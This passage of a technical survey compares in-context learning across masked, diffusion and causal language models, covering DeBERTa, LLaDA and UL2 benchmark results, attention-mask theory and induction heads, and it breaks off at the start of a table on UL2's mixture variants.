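Samuel ran DeBERTa on most of the original GPT-3 tests and compared it with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The tests used the prompts written for GPT-3, except in translation, where DeBERTa produced no meaningful output with them. The table gives average scores with no examples, one example, and several examples (four or more, depending on the task). All rows except the first are recalculated from the individual task scores, because some of the published GPT-3 averages don't match those scores.

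| Tasks | GPT-3, none | DeBERTa, none | GPT-3, one | DeBERTa, one | GPT-3, several | DeBERTa, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 55.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 69.6 |
| Text completion and Winograd schemas | 65.9 | 70.2 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 75.4 |
| Commonsense and science questions | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.3 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Closed-book question answering | 9.6 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 7.3 | 20.5 | 10.7 |
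| Translation (BLEU) | 3.2 | 1.3 | 20.4 | 13.8 | 24.9 | 15.0 |

DeBERTa does better with examples than without them in every row of the table. Going from no examples to several improves its score about as much as GPT-3's in language understanding (4.2 points against 4.1) and much more in text completion (5.2 against 0.9). GPT-3 gains more in closed-book question answering and translation. A masked objective therefore doesn't prevent in-context learning, though the benefit depends heavily on the task.

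Part of DeBERTa's lead in language understanding comes from CommitmentBank, a three-label task that GPT-3 misread without examples. GPT-3 scored 19.6, below the 33 expected from guessing evenly, and DeBERTa scored 66.1. When both models were given several examples, the gap shrank to about 5 points, with GPT-3 at 69.6 and DeBERTa at 75.0. DeBERTa's lead on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, stayed at 18 points.

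GPT-3 and DeBERTa both scored about 50%, no better than chance, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed because it processes text only from left to right, but DeBERTa processes it in both directions. Samuel blames the prompt template, which has not worked for any of the models. With this template, at least, bidirectional attention alone is not enough to solve the task.

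In closed-book question answering, a model must recall facts without a passage to consult. Samuel suggests that masked training puts less pressure on a model to store facts in its weights, since it can often find them in the visible text around a gap. DeBERTa may also score lower because it has to generate its answers. It is behind on exactly the two groups of tasks that require generating text, and level or ahead on the three where it ranks given answers. The comparison can't separate poor recall from poor generation, since a model with perfect recall would still lose points if the workaround for generating text garbled its answers.

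DeBERTa's in-context performance improves with size. With one example, its SuperGLUE average rises from 51.1 at 0.1 billion parameters to 57.6 at 0.4 billion, 64.9 at 0.9 billion and 68.4 at 1.5 billion. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 68.9. Translation ability appears at larger sizes, with scores of 0.1, 3.1, 11.2 and 13.8 for the same four models. *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) describes in-context learning in masked models as apparent only from about 900 million parameters. That threshold fits translation better than language understanding, which improves steadily from the smallest model up.

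### Data, computation and prompt length

The two models differ in far more than their objectives. DeBERTa was trained on 78 gigabytes of fairly clean English, repeated dozens of times. GPT-3's training text was almost ten times larger. DeBERTa's small English corpus probably hurt its translation and may have hurt its recall of facts. But DeBERTa processed a trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, and used more than three times as much computation, so its lead in language understanding isn't evidence that MLM is more efficient.

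DeBERTa had fewer supervised tokens than GPT-3, about 150 billion compared with 300 billion, but gained as much from examples in language understanding. A model evidently doesn't need a loss on every token to learn in context, though DeBERTa's additional computation could have compensated for any disadvantage from having fewer supervised tokens.

Long prompts were a disadvantage for DeBERTa, which was pretrained on texts of at most 512 tokens, a quarter of GPT-3's context window. DeBERTa represents positions by their distance from each other, so it can process longer inputs, and it could retrieve a six-digit number hidden in essays much longer than its training texts. But its average SuperGLUE score fell once prompts contained eight or more examples, which Samuel attributes mainly to imperfect handling of long prompts. Pretraining on longer texts might therefore improve its few-shot scores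 without changing the objective.

Another way to fit the prompt to a masked model is to ask for a single token. Clavié and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on 20 million instruction examples. In 80% of them, a single mask replaced the answer, and the rest had tokens masked at random. Without examples in the prompt, the model scored 43.1 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. That was 93% of the score of a Llama 3 model with more than twice as many parameters. Multitask finetuning contributed to this result, so it is weaker evidence of what masked pretraining alone provides. Older encoders such as RoBERTa did noticeably worse after the same training, which suggests that a suitable format helps only if the model has learned enough in pretraining.

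### Masked diffusion and the likelihood of a text

DeBERTa learned from texts in which a small, fixed share of the tokens was missing. Masked diffusion models vary that share from 0 to 100%, so they also learn to write when little or nothing is visible. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA this way, with bidirectional attention throughout. For each text, training draws a masking rate t evenly between 0 and 1 and hides every token with probability t. The loss is

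L = −E[(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃)]

where i runs over the hidden positions, x̃ is the corrupted text, and E is the average over texts, masking rates and choices of hidden tokens. The factor 1/t compensates for the number of targets. At a rate of 0.1, about a tenth of the tokens carry a loss, and each counts ten times.

With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text:

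E[−log p(x)] ≤ L

The chain rule helps explain why. It lets us write the probability of a two-token text as either p(x₁)p(x₂ | x₁) or p(x₂)p(x₁ | x₂). A causal model learns only the first form, while a masked diffusion model learns both, and its loss averages their negative logarithms. For longer texts, the loss averages over every order in which the tokens could be predicted.

Suppose the model generates text by revealing one token at a time in a random order. The probability that it produces a given text is then the product of its token probabilities, averaged over all orders. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the loss is an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood. BERT's fixed 15% masking rate covers only one stage of this process, and its loss gives no such bound.

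Nie, Zhu and colleagues argue that this property gives LLaDA the potential for in-context learning. The property isn't necessary, since DeBERTa learned in context after training at a low masking rate. Varying the rate does give a model more practice at filling long gaps. It hides all of the last ten tokens in one text out of 11, compared with one in 170 million at a constant 15%.

Even so, LLaDA's pretraining practically never includes a long, fully visible prompt followed by an empty answer. When the last ten tokens are all hidden, the average masking rate is 92%, so most of the preceding text is usually hidden too. If the model can still use long, fully visible prompts, in-context learning doesn't require an exact match with the training task.

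### LLaDA's few-shot scores

LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. To answer a prompt, it starts with a block of mask tokens, predicts all of them at once, keeps its most confident predictions and masks the rest again. It repeats these steps until no masks remain. Nie, Zhu and colleagues compared LLaDA with two causal models from Meta under the same test conditions. The table shows some of the results.

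| Task, with number of examples | LLaDA 8B, 2.3T tokens | Llama 3 8B, 15T tokens | Llama 2 7B, 2T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions (5) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 45.9 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks (3) | 49.8 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
| WinoGrande, pronoun reference (5) | 74.8 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (4) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 14.3 |
| MBPP, short programs (4) | 38.2 | 47.4 | 18.4 |
| HellaSwag, likely continuations (0) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
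| PIQA, everyday physical knowledge (0) | 74.4 | 80.6 | 79.1 |

LLaDA beats Llama 2, which trained on a similar number of tokens, in every few-shot test that the paper reports for both. It loses to Llama 2 on HellaSwag and PIQA, where the models were given no examples. If masked training specifically damaged learning from examples, one would expect the opposite pattern. But the models' training data also differed, and Nie, Zhu and colleagues think this explains much of LLaDA's strength in mathematics and Chinese.

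The LLaDA researchers also trained causal models on the same data. At 1 billion parameters, the two kinds of model had the same architecture and settings, while the larger models differed slightly in size. LLaDA performed about as well overall as the causal models on six tasks, up to about 10²³ training operations. It did worse on PIQA, but the gap narrowed with scale. This comparison is better evidence than the one with Llama, but neither tests the same task with and without examples, so neither measures how much the examples helped.

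A test with Chinese poems shows how the direction of a question can favour one objective. When the researchers asked for the line after a given one, GPT-4o was right 82.7% of the time and the instruction-tuned LLaDA 48.8%. When they asked for the line before, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 34.3% and LLaDA's only to 42.4%. GPT-4o had clearly learned many of the poems but had trouble retrieving their lines in reverse order, so the performance of causal models, too, depends on how well a question matches their training.

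Bidirectional attention also allows the question to come before the examples or between them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Place the Query?*, tested each position with four examples on LLaDA and Dream, a diffusion model built from a causal one. The models did best on mathematics problems with the question at the end, and on Sudoku puzzles with the question at the beginning. On GSM8K, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points across question positions, compared with 1.4 across different choices of examples. Putting the question last, a convention from causal models, may therefore understate what a diffusion model can do, but by a modest amount on these tasks.

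### Larger diffusion models in 2026

iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA that also has 8 billion parameters, caught up with the widely used causal model Qwen2.5 7B before instruction tuning. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained iLLaDA from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. It averaged 63.9 on eight tests, while Qwen2.5 averaged 63.3 and LLaDA 51.1. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 77.1 and iLLaDA 67.1 on a different set of tests, but Qwen2.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning.

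iLLaDA's narrow lead over Qwen2.5 before tuning depends on which Qwen2.5 scores one uses. The comparison gives Qwen2.5 71.9 on MMLU, 63.9 on BBH and 78.9 on GSM8K. The earlier LLaDA paper lists 74.2, 70.4 and 85.4, taken from a different source. With those figures, iLLaDA would be barely ahead on the first two tests and behind on the third. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the two models are roughly level before tuning.

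Nie, Min and colleagues also found a better way to score multiple-choice answers than the likelihood bound. Their method hides the whole answer, then reveals its tokens one at a time, each time choosing the one to which the model gives the highest probability, and adds up the log-probabilities. This raised iLLaDA's HellaSwag score from 74.3 to 76.6 with the same weights. So LLaDA's weak scores on such tests may have come partly from the scoring rule, as DeBERTa's had on ReCoRD.

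Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *LLaDA MoE v2*. They trained a masked diffusion model from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens. It has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It averaged 58.6 over 15 tests, while Qwen3, a causal model with the same total and active sizes, averaged 64.4 after training on 36 trillion tokens. The gap was 0.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.9 on GSM8K and 17.3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Masked diffusion predicts only half the tokens on average, so the diffusion model learned from about 12 trillion supervised tokens, a third of Qwen3's number.

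Public models such as these differ in their data and training methods, and *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that controlled comparisons remain scarce. Perplexity comparisons can't replace them. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model with 1.7 billion parameters. One was trained to correct randomly substituted tokens instead of filling in masks, and it beat both the causal and the masked model on GSM8K despite having a worse perplexity.

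Diffusion pretraining also appears to need far less extra computation than the factor of 16 that earlier work suggested, according to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which compared about 1,700 models at matched computation using newer designs and exact likelihoods. Some of those designs partly restore the causal order. Nearly all large diffusion models now generate blocks of 4 to 32 tokens from left to right, filling in the tokens within each block in parallel.

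## What theory says about attention order and in-context learning

DeBERTa's results show that a model can learn from examples in a prompt without left-to-right attention, but they do not show whether such attention helps or hinders. Theorists cannot prove results about real language, so they study prompts that contain small regression problems instead of text. A causal mask does not help in these problems, and in one prominent analysis it hurts performance.

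### A regression problem inside a prompt

The prompt holds n solved examples and a query:

(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), x_query

Each xᵢ is a list of d numbers, and its label is yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w is a hidden list of weights. Every prompt has a new w, so a model can't memorise it during training and has to infer it from the examples. The standard solution is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise

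L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

With exact labels and d independent examples, least squares recovers w perfectly. Gradient descent reaches the same solution gradually. It starts from w = 0 and repeats the step

w ← w + (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where η sets the step size. Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to its remaining error.

Attention layers can imitate these steps. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues published a construction for simplified layers that leave out the softmax. One token holds each example together with its label. Let rⱼ be the error that remains at example j, which at first is just the label yⱼ. One layer then computes

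rⱼ ← rⱼ − (η/n) Σᵢ rᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

The attention weight is xᵢ·xⱼ, which measures the similarity of the two inputs, and the error rᵢ is what moves between positions. This matches one step of gradient descent, because adding (η/n) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ to the weights w, which the network never stores, would change the prediction at xⱼ by exactly the sum in the formula. The query's token starts with a zero in place of its label, attends to all the examples but not itself, and ends up holding the negative of the prediction.

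### The same layers under a causal mask

In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2024) proved that a stack of these layers performs gradient descent step by step, then studied how a causal mask changes this. They call the two versions "prefixLM" and "causalLM", but in their analysis the names refer only to the attention mask.

With a prefix mask, all the examples can attend to each other, so each layer performs a full gradient descent step over all of them and the prediction converges to least squares. Under a causal mask, the sum in the update at example j includes only examples 1 through j. The first example's error is therefore updated using only its own label, and the second's using two labels, so each position behaves as if it had its own weights wⱼ. The query can attend to every example, but the errors at early positions were computed from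 too little data.

As the number of layers grows, the weights at successive positions converge to those of online gradient descent, which handles the examples one at a time:

wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ + (yⱼ₊₁ − wⱼ·xⱼ₊₁) xⱼ₊₁ / ‖xⱼ₊₁‖²

Each update makes the prediction exactly right for the newest example, even if that worsens the fit to the earlier ones. Online gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if its steps shrink over time. These steps don't shrink, so the causal version may miss the least-squares solution no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

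A one-dimensional case shows the problem. The examples are (1, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 1), whose labels are 2x plus noise of +1, 0 and −1. The least-squares slope is (3 + 8 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 2. The online rule reduces here to y/x for the latest example, so the three positions converge to slopes of 3, 2 and 1, and the query uses the last. For a query of x = 3, the online rule predicts 3, while least squares predicts 6. Because the online prediction depends only on the last example, reversing the order would change it to 9, and adding more examples would not help.

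The table follows the slope that the query uses, with η/n set to 0.1.

| Layers | Prefix mask | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 |

After one layer, both masks give the same result because every position's initial error is its own label. After three layers, the causal version happens to be closer to the least-squares slope, and it approaches the bad limit only after many layers. The theorem describes that limit, which may differ a lot from what a shallow network computes.

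Whether the causal version converges also depends on noise in the labels. With exact labels it does converge in this setting, but slowly. An online update can then never move the weights further from the true ones, and if the inputs point evenly in all directions, each example removes on average 1/d of the remaining squared error in the weights. With d = 16, about 7.6% of that error is left after 40 examples, whereas least squares has no error after 16 linearly independent examples.

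Ding and colleagues tested the constructed layers with exact labels and 16 inputs, so their experiments show this slowness and not a permanent failure. With 40 examples, the causal version's squared error on queries stayed above 0.1 however many layers it had, while the prefix version's kept falling. The causal version needed more than 100 examples to get below 0.01, even with unlimited layers. Shifting the inputs away from zero, which makes them point in similar directions, made it perform even worse.

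### Trained models

Ding and colleagues also trained ordinary 24-layer softmax transformers on 64,000 prompts, each with 40 examples and 20 queries. Some of the networks reused one set of weights in every layer, which makes them more like the repeated steps in the theory.

| Task and measure | Separate layers, prefix | Separate layers, causal | Shared layers, prefix | Shared layers, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
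| Linear regression, squared error | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.0086 | 0.19 |
| Non-linear regression, squared error | 0.00009 | 0.0029 | 0.00015 | 0.0027 |
| Three-way classification, % wrong | 27.6 | 32.1 | 24.1 | 27.0 |

The prefix mask does better in every comparison, but the size of some gaps depends on how the models were trained. According to the appendices of *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, shuffling the examples during training nearly closed the classification gap for models with separate layers, leaving 26.1% against 26.2%. The gap in linear regression remained, at 0.0026 against 0.011. The prefix models also needed fewer training prompts before they stopped memorising and began to generalise, so slower learning may explain part of the causal models' disadvantage.

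*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) supports that reading. In its experiments, a GPT-2-style model with a causal mask was trained on exact labels. From layer to layer, the model's predictions approached the least-squares solution at about the rate of an iterative form of Newton's method, which is exponentially faster than gradient descent. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three of those iterations. The limit Ding and colleagues derived therefore applies to one particular setting of the weights. A late position in a causal model can read every earlier example, and a trained network can use that information better than the construction does.

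Ding and colleagues also tested language models. They pretrained T5-style decoders from scratch with span corruption, using either a prefix mask or a causal mask, and finetuned them on the FLAN tasks. At the largest size, the prefix model scored 39.5 on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, and the causal model scored 30.5. On BBH with three examples, the scores were 35.8 and 32.0. At the smallest size, the MMLU scores were 28.8 and 28.0, both close to the 25 expected from guessing. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2, which had been pretrained on a mixture of objectives, scored 81.4 on MMLU after finetuning with a prefix mask and 78.0 after finetuning with a causal mask.

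These scores fit the BigScience results after multitask finetuning, where the non-causal decoder with span corruption also beat the causal one. But there are no scores without examples, so the prefix mask may have helped the models process the question as much as it helped them learn from the examples. None of the language models in these tests had been pretrained with CLM alone, and Ding and colleagues say they do not claim that a prefix mask would help such a model.

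A captioning experiment with PaLI-X, a 55-billion-parameter model for images and text, comes closer to separating the two effects. The researchers finetuned it with each of three attention masks in its encoder and gave it four captioned images as examples. The causal mask scored 102.3 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Letting each image and its caption attend to each other raised the score to 104.8, and letting all the examples attend to each other raised it to 106.7. More than half of the gain came from attention within an example, which the theory doesn't cover because it represents each example as a single token. With eight examples, attention within examples accounted for 1.1 of the 2.6 points gained.

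### Learning from earlier examples or from all the others

Ding and colleagues compared two attention masks, training for the same predictions under both. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two training objectives in theory and lets the examples in the context attend to each other under both.

Training uses T tasks with N examples each. The model f takes a set of context examples and an input x, and ℓ measures the error of its prediction. In the masked objective, the model predicts each label from all the other examples of the task:

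R(masked) = (1/TN) Σₜ Σⱼ ℓ(yₜⱼ, f(all examples of task t except j, xₜⱼ))

In the causal objective, it predicts each label from the preceding examples, so the sum starts at the second:

R(causal) = (1/T(N − 1)) Σₜ Σⱼ≥₂ ℓ(yₜⱼ, f(examples 1 to j − 1 of task t, xₜⱼ))

The analysis assumes that the examples of a task are independent draws from one distribution and that their order carries no information. It also assumes that small changes in a prediction or label change the loss at most in proportion, and that small changes in the examples or the query change the prediction at most in proportion. Finally, it limits how varied the tasks can be through a number s that acts like a dimension.

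The result concerns the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model does on new tasks than the best model of the same kind. With k examples in the prompt, where k is at most N, the excess risk for both objectives is at most a constant times

T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/D) + k^(−1/D) + N^(−1)

where D is the number of dimensions of an input and its label together. The terms reflect the limited number of training tasks, the limited number of examples per task, the shortness of the prompt, and the examples that each objective leaves out of the context.

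Causal training makes many of its predictions from very few examples, but these short contexts increase the average error by only a constant factor. A context of m examples represents its task with an error of order m^(−1/D). Averaged over all lengths up to N, this error is about D/(D − 1) times its value at length N, or 1.05 times when D is 21.

Matching upper bounds do not prove that the two objectives perform equally well, because either could do much better than its bound. These bounds are also very loose. With D at 21, halving the term for prompt length would take about two million times as many examples. (The rate improves if the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions.)

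Liu and colleagues trained a bidirectional encoder, the Masked Pair Encoder, which represents each example as one token and predicts a single hidden label from the rest. They compared it with a GPT-2-style causal transformer on functions of 20 inputs. The two models performed almost equally well on linear regression, where the encoder closely matched least squares once it had more than 20 examples. The models also performed similarly on noisy labels, random decision trees and small random neural networks.

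The encoder and the causal model did not always have the same size or training. For linear regression, the encoder had 6 layers and trained for 200,000 steps, while the causal model had 12 layers and trained for 500,000. On the neural-network task, both had 12 layers and trained for 300,000 steps, but the encoder processed eight copies of each prompt, with a different label hidden in each. The comparison therefore shows that masked training can produce this kind of in-context learning, but it doesn't show which objective is more efficient.

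The strong causal baseline also seems to conflict with the deficits that Ding and colleagues measured. A likely reason is that Ding and colleagues used less training data. They reused 64,000 prompts 100 times, while Liu and colleagues generated fresh prompts throughout, about 32 million for the causal model on linear regression. Ding and colleagues also used narrower networks.

### Why causal language models can still be better to prompt

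The theory doesn't contradict the finding that CLM models do better than prefix and masked models when prompted straight after pretraining. The toy models in these studies are trained directly on the task they are tested on, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and acquires in-context learning as a by-product. Which objective produces more in-context learning depends on what can be learned from the text and how many predictions the model makes during training, and the theory leaves out both.

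The comparison by Ding and colleagues removes CLM's advantage in supervised tokens. In the regression experiments, the models learn from 20 queries per prompt under either mask, so the prefix model gets better access to the examples without losing training signal.

The toy problems also don't test generation. Each answer is one number or label, which a model can produce in a single pass, so CLM's training in writing longer answers doesn't help on these problems.

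The theory counts against the stronger claim that causal attention is what makes in-context learning possible. It suggests that causal models learn in context despite their mask, and that their advantage in prompting comes from the pretraining objective. It can't show this for natural language, where word order carries meaning and examples are not drawn independently from a simple distribution.

### Induction heads in bidirectional models

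Other work looks for the mechanism inside trained networks. An attention head is one of the averages that an attention layer computes in parallel. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" it makes B more probable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how this works in a two-layer causal transformer. In the first layer, the position of B copies information about the token before it, A. In the second, the later A attends to the position that carries this information and copies B from it. The same steps let a model look up the label of an item that appeared earlier in the prompt.

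*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in large models as well as small ones. The evidence is clearest in small models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that removing the heads from an attention-only model impairs its in-context learning, and that this ability improves sharply when the heads appear during training.

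Masked diffusion models form induction heads too. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small causal and masked diffusion models with the same architecture on web text. They tested each model on 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much the repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token. Models with one layer gained almost nothing. In models with two or three layers, the ability to use the repetition appeared abruptly during training, and it appeared earlier in the diffusion models than in the causal ones.

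The mechanism has to differ slightly in the diffusion models because the token to be predicted is hidden, so they use its neighbours instead. Some first-layer heads copy information from the left neighbour and others from the right, and second-layer heads attend to a position with matching neighbours. The mechanism worked about equally well whether the intact copy came earlier or later in the text, with gains of 4.13 and 4.07 for two layers.

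The diffusion model's advantage over the causal model depended on seeing both sides of the gap. With nearby tokens visible on both sides, the two-layer diffusion model gained 4.39 nats (a factor of about 81 in probability), and the causal model gained 3.46 (about 32). With nearby tokens visible only on the left, the diffusion model gained 2.23 (about 9). A prompt that ends where the answer should begin provides only the left side, so this may be one reason causal models do well with ordinary prompts. However, the models were tiny, and random tokens are very different from language.

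Large encoders trained with MLM also have induction heads, at least for proteins. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, which predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. When a random sequence contained the same segment twice, both models filled a gap in one copy correctly more than 99% of the time. On natural proteins containing two copies of a segment that differed by mutations, they were right about 79% of the time. In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 attention heads mattered consistently for the mutated repeats. Only about seven of those were induction heads, which attended from the gap to the matching position in the other copy and were the first group of heads to make the right answer more probable.

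No published study seems to have looked for induction heads in a BERT-style encoder trained on text, so the mechanism behind DeBERTa's in-context learning is unknown. Finding induction heads there might not explain that learning, because *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that in larger causal models, removing them hurts few-shot learning little more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples, hurts it much more. Many function-vector heads start as induction heads and change function later in training. It is not known whether this change also happens in bidirectional models.

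## Mixing denoising and language modelling in one pretraining run

CLM trains a model to continue text, and span corruption trains it to use the text on both sides of a gap. Training one model to do both is a natural way to combine their strengths, and several early models took this approach. XLNet (2019) predicts tokens in random order, so each prediction can use previously predicted tokens on either side. UniLM (2019) keeps BERT's mask tokens but switches one network between causal, bidirectional and prefix attention masks. GLM (2022) moves spans of tokens to the end and generates them from left to right, with bidirectional attention over the remaining text. CM3 (2022) also moves spans to the end, but it uses a causal mask and computes a loss on every token, much like the hybrid objective that Artetxe and colleagues tested.

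### How UL2 builds its mixture

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, treat most of these objectives as one operation with different settings. The operation, SpanCorrupt(μ, r, n), removes runs of tokens (spans) from a text, and the model then generates the missing spans as output. It has three settings:

- μ is the mean length of a span.
- r is the share of the text's tokens that go missing.
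- n is the number of spans.

Removing a share r of a text of L tokens in spans of mean length μ takes about rL/μ spans, so r and μ usually determine the number of spans, n. T5's span corruption uses μ = 3 and r = 0.15.

CLM roughly corresponds to μ = L, r = 1 and n = 1. One span covers the whole text, so the input contains only a gap marker, and the model generates everything from left to right. Prefix language modelling with a prefix of P tokens has μ = L − P, r = 1 − P/L and n = 1, provided the span ends where the text ends. For example, a 384-token prefix in a 512-token text leaves one span of 128 tokens, so r = 0.25.

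UL2 trains on seven settings at once, in about equal proportions. Tay and colleagues call each setting a denoiser, because the model restores a damaged text, and sort them into three families:

- R-denoisers (regular) resemble T5's objective. They hide 15% of the text in spans with a mean length of 3 or 8.
- The S-denoiser (sequential) is prefix language modelling. It hides the end of the text, on average the last quarter.
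- X-denoisers (extreme) hide a lot of text, or long stretches of it. Three of them hide 50%, with mean span lengths of 3, 8 and 64, and the fourth hides 15% with a mean length of 64.

The table applies one denoiser from each family to a sentence of 20 words, with every word as one token.

| Denoiser | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| R (μ = 3, r = 0.15) | The bank was steep and muddy so (gap 1) boat by the bridge and walked home along the road | (gap 1) we left the |
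| S (μ = L/4, r = 0.25) | The bank was steep and muddy so we left the boat by the bridge and | walked home along the road |
| X (μ = 3, r = 0.5) | The (gap 1) and muddy so (gap 2) by the bridge and (gap 3) the road | (gap 1) bank was steep (gap 2) we left the boat (gap 3) walked home along |

In the R example, the surrounding words leave few plausible ways to fill the gap. In the S example, many endings would fit because no later text limits them. The X example has text on both sides of each gap, but so little that the model must write much of the sentence.

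Each input also carries a marker that identifies the family. When developers later finetune or prompt the model, they can add one of the three markers to select the matching mode.

For texts of equal length, the seven settings hide 31% of the tokens on average. That is about twice the share in T5's objective but less than a third of the share on which CLM computes a loss. Only about one token in 28 is a target for plain continuation of an intact text, because the S-denoiser makes up a seventh of the mixture and predicts a quarter of each text.

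The mixture works with encoder-decoders and non-causal decoders. Tay and colleagues left out encoders, which they consider "somewhat deprecated" because each task needs its own classification head. Their baseline for finetuning is therefore T5's objective and not a BERT-style model. (GPT-BERT later combined CLM with BERT's way of predicting each hidden token in place.)

### Results at small scale

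In the first experiments, the models trained on about 32 billion tokens of C4. The team finetuned each one on SuperGLUE and three text-generation tasks, and also tested the pretrained models on the same tasks with one solved example in the prompt. In XSum, one of the generation tasks, the model writes a one-sentence summary of a news article, and the score measures its overlap with a human summary on a scale from 0 to 100.

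The decoders make the fairest comparison because they all have 167 million parameters. The CLM model has a causal mask and the others have a prefix mask.

| Objective, 167M decoder | SuperGLUE, finetuned | SuperGLUE, one example | XSum, one example | Loss per token on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 62.2 | 39.2 | 1.2 | 2.35 |
| Prefix language modelling | 62.4 | 42.5 | 1.1 | 2.54 |
| Span corruption | 67.7 | 38.5 | 1.2 | 3.62 |
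| Half CLM, half span corruption | 63.4 | 40.8 | 3.0 | 2.38 |
| UL2 | 65.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 2.34 |

UL2 beats CLM by 3.3 points on finetuned SuperGLUE here, compared with 5.4 points for span corruption, and it predicts held-out text as well as CLM does. Its XSum score is clearly the best, though still low. Among encoder-decoders, which have 335 million parameters, UL2 came first on both finetuned SuperGLUE (73.1, against 72.0 for span corruption) and one-example XSum (11.5 against 7.5).

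The team then repeated three of the runs with larger models and half a trillion tokens.

| Model | SuperGLUE, finetuned | SuperGLUE, one example | XSum, finetuned | XSum, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-like: 0.5B causal decoder, CLM | 62.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 1.1 |
| T5-like: 1B encoder-decoder, span corruption | 84.7 | 29.4 | 35.6 | 7.8 |
| UL2: 1B encoder-decoder | 83.3 | 45.4 | 35.9 | 11.1 |

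Compared with the T5-like model, UL2 scores 1.4 points lower on finetuned SuperGLUE but 16 points higher when the prompt has one example, so mixing the objectives seems to avoid most of the trade-off.

### How universal the gains are

*UL2* presents the mixture as a recipe for models that do well on any kind of task. These experiments are weaker support for that than the tables make it seem, because the prompted scores are close to what guessing would achieve. Five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks offer two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 on them, and an average of 45 is weak evidence of any ability. With three times the parameters and 16 times the text, the GPT-like model's one-example score also fell from 39.2 to 36.4 and the T5-like model's from 38.5 to 29.4. Since the scores fell even though the models were much better, they are a poor measure of in-context learning.

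The GPT-like baseline is weak too. It has half the parameters of the encoder-decoders, though it needs about the same computation. Its finetuned SuperGLUE score barely improved with scale, from 62.2 to 62.3, while the T5-like model gained almost 13 points over the same range. BERT-Large, which is smaller than the 0.5B decoder, had scored 69.0, so the GPT-like model's finetuning may have gone badly.

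Tay and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that the objective matters more than the architecture. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) draws the same conclusion, but the experiment it cites supports parameter count as an explanation at least as much. All the models in that experiment were trained with span corruption. The encoder-decoder clearly beat an ordinary decoder, but a decoder enlarged to about the same number of parameters as the encoder-decoder did almost as well.

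The paper's headline figures, average gains of 43.6% over the T5-like model and 76.1% over the GPT-like one across nine measures, come from the smaller models. Finetuning contributes almost nothing to the first figure, since UL2's gains on the four finetuned tasks are between 0.4% and 2.6%. The large percentages come mostly from prompted tasks on which the baselines scored close to zero. On ToTTo, where a model describes part of a table in words, the GPT-like model scored 0.2 and UL2 scored 6.5, a gain of 3,150%. For XSum, the paper lists a gain of 1,754%, which implies a baseline score of about 0.6, but its raw results give a baseline of 1.16, which would make the gain 892%. Tay and colleagues normalised the percentages before averaging them, so the headline figures are much smaller than these but still depend heavily on tasks that every model did badly.

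### The trade-off inside the mixture

Another set of runs varied the components of the mixture and shows where its abilities come from. The table lists eight of the twelve variants, using Tay and colleagues' letters. All except A combine the listed span lengths with masking rates of 15% and 50%.

| Variant | Mean span lengths | Share of S-denoising | SuperGLUE, finetuned | XSum, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
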